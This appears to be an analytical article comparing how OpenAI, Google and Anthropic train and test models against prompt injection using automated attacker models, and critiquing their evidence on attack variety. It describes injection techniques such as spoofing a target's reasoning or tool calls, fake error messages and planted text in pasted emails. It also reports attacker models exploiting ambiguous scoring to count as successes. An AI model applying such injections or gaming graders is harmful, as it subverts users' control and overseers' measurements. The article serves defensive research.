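For their main test of variety, Wallace and colleagues used an early run that trained the attacker against nine defender models with fixed weights. After training, they took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had found diverse strategies suited to different models.

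Failed transfer is only indirect evidence that the attacks use different techniques. An attack that broke a weak defender will often fail on a strong one, whatever technique it uses. An attack that works on 60% of tries will also fail on the other 40% by chance, even against the same defender. And an attacker could adapt the details of a single technique to each defender. Successful transfer doesn't show that the techniques are similar either, since nine quite different techniques would all transfer perfectly if every defender were vulnerable to all of them. Labelling the techniques in each attack would have been more informative.

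For the finished GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues rely on "qualitative inspection", which they say showed strong diversity across attempts, even within one environment. Reading attacks is a reasonable check, since it revealed repetition in RL-Hammer's attacks that several automatic scores had not detected. But Wallace and colleagues do not say how many attacks they read or what they counted as different, and they report no such inspection of GPT-5.5's attacks. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-Red's training widened or narrowed GPT-5.5's initial range of attacks, or how far pretraining and post-training had already limited that range.

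The paper also prints attacks for eight randomly chosen goals, which give a rough idea of the range. At least three imitate the target's own reasoning, and a fourth imitates one of its tool calls. All four would probably count as structural spoofing in PIAtlas. Another poses as an error message from a software check. One family of attacks seems more common than the others, though eight examples are too few to estimate proportions.

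Some of the apparent variety among OpenAI's attackers came from exploiting the scoring. In one example, the target had instructions to avoid emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use ambiguous cases like this. A red team that counted these cases as a separate technique would overstate what the attacker had found.

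In a copy of a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a blog post published with the paper. GPT-5.5 without attacker training did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red's training therefore explains only part of its advantage over the human testers. Wallace and colleagues also accept that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

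### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. When GPT-Red wrote new indirect injections for the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. Resistance to attacks that imitate the target's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%.

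All three figures measure resistance to the kinds of attack that GPT-Red produces, which GPT-5.6 had trained on. Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests, in which they trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. On these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors may account for some of the failures, but even the lowest failure rate, about 11%, is far above 0.05%, so measured resistance depends heavily on the choice of test attacks. The stronger half may also contain better versions of the same techniques, in which case it tests resistance to stronger attacks more than to different kinds of attack.

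The best test of GPT-5.6 against unfamiliar techniques used attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition. The model resisted all of them, and the one recorded success turned out to be a scoring error. This is encouraging because the attacks came from a different source. But the people who wrote them were not writing them for use against GPT-5.6, and someone who could test attacks on it would probably write different ones.

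None of these results shows how much the variety of the attacks contributed. To measure this, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of GPT-5.6 on the same number of less varied attacks. Comparisons with earlier releases don't help much, because OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's predecessors to train some of them. The paper dates this practice to GPT-5.2 and the blog post to GPT-5.3.

### Google's reward for new techniques

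Google tries to get variety through the reward itself. Its earlier report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini's resistance to planted instructions. Damianakis and Psounis add that Google trained Gemini on a wide range of attacks because a model trained on hand-written attacks might not resist others.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety and security report, describes a newer system that rewards its attacker for fundamentally different ways of manipulating the target, not for new wordings of an old one. This resembles CoFiBreak's reward for rare techniques, and it addresses the weakness of bonuses that an attacker can earn by rewording. The reward depends on how techniques are judged to be new, but Google has published neither its list of strategies nor any coverage figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell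 whether the system rewards techniques that really differ or counts, say, six versions of a false claim to authority as separate techniques.

The same report gives the result mentioned earlier for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived 60% of scenarios against a general attacker making 150 attempts but only 36% against one confined to a single technique. In at least 24% of scenarios, therefore, only the restricted attacker succeeded. The share of scenarios in which the model survived both attackers could be from 0% to 36%, depending on how much their successes overlapped.

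The attacker with one technique did better, which is evidence that a red team needs more than variety. A search that spreads its attempts widely can give each technique too few. Suppose a technique works on 2% of attempts. If all 150 attempts use it, it has a 95% chance of breaking a scenario at least once. If the search divides those attempts evenly among 30 techniques, each gets five, and this technique's chance falls to about 10%. A broad search can identify promising techniques, but measuring the worst case requires many attempts with each of them.

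The result concerns one model and one technique, which the model's developer chose for a report. It shows that general search can miss a serious weakness, but not how often this happens.

### Anthropic's training gap

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a weakness that appeared after the model was trained on data that lacked variety. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results. Early snapshots then became *more* likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation, such as an email from someone else.

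The gap was in the attacks' location, not their construction. PIAtlas excludes location by design, so a training set could have included all 34 of its techniques and still had the same gap if every attack arrived through a tool. ASPIRE's count includes location, so it would have been more likely to reveal the gap.

One plausible explanation is that the model had learned to treat a tool result as a warning sign and text in the user's message as trustworthy. Damianakis and Psounis give no success rates for the snapshots, so the size of the effect is unclear. It is also unclear whether Anthropic tested this explanation. The case is still consistent with He and colleagues' experiment on clustered training attacks, and it comes from the development of a commercial model rather than a small open one.

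Anthropic's other published results are mostly attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Opus 5, no prompt-injection attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those the model will meet, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. And if most of the attacks used similar techniques, the result would be weak evidence of robustness to other techniques.

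### What the three developers measured and disclosed

| | Evidence about variety | Evidence about robustness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks that failed to transfer among nine defenders; inspection of attacks | Success rates of GPT-Red's attacks, including held-out sets, and of human attacks |
| Google | A reward for new techniques, with no published list or coverage figures | Survival after 150 attempts, and survival against one technique |
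| Anthropic | A weakness linked to where the training attacks appeared | Success rates, some of them after a stated number of attempts |

OpenAI has published the most about how it trains its attacker, and Google's comparison provides the most information about what a general search can overlook. Anthropic has the most direct report of a gap in the attacks used for training leading to a weakness in a model. The robustness figures can't be used to rank the companies' models, because the scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts all differ. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, which raises the question of who checks the tests.

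Counting successful attacks would not supply the missing evidence about variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks of two attackers, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. They then tested both versions against new attacks on 40 scenarios chosen because they were easy to break. The version trained on the larger set failed on up to 19 scenarios, and the other on up to 11. The larger set produced the weaker defence in three of four setups, which the researchers attribute partly to attackers reusing the same tricks. The test was small, and the two sets may have differed in other ways.

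OpenAI could publish a better measure without releasing GPT-Red, which it keeps internal for safety reasons. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red readily follows high-level guidance about strategy, so OpenAI could have it work through a public list of techniques, label its successes by the same rules that outside researchers use, and report how many techniques worked, including those it found without guidance.
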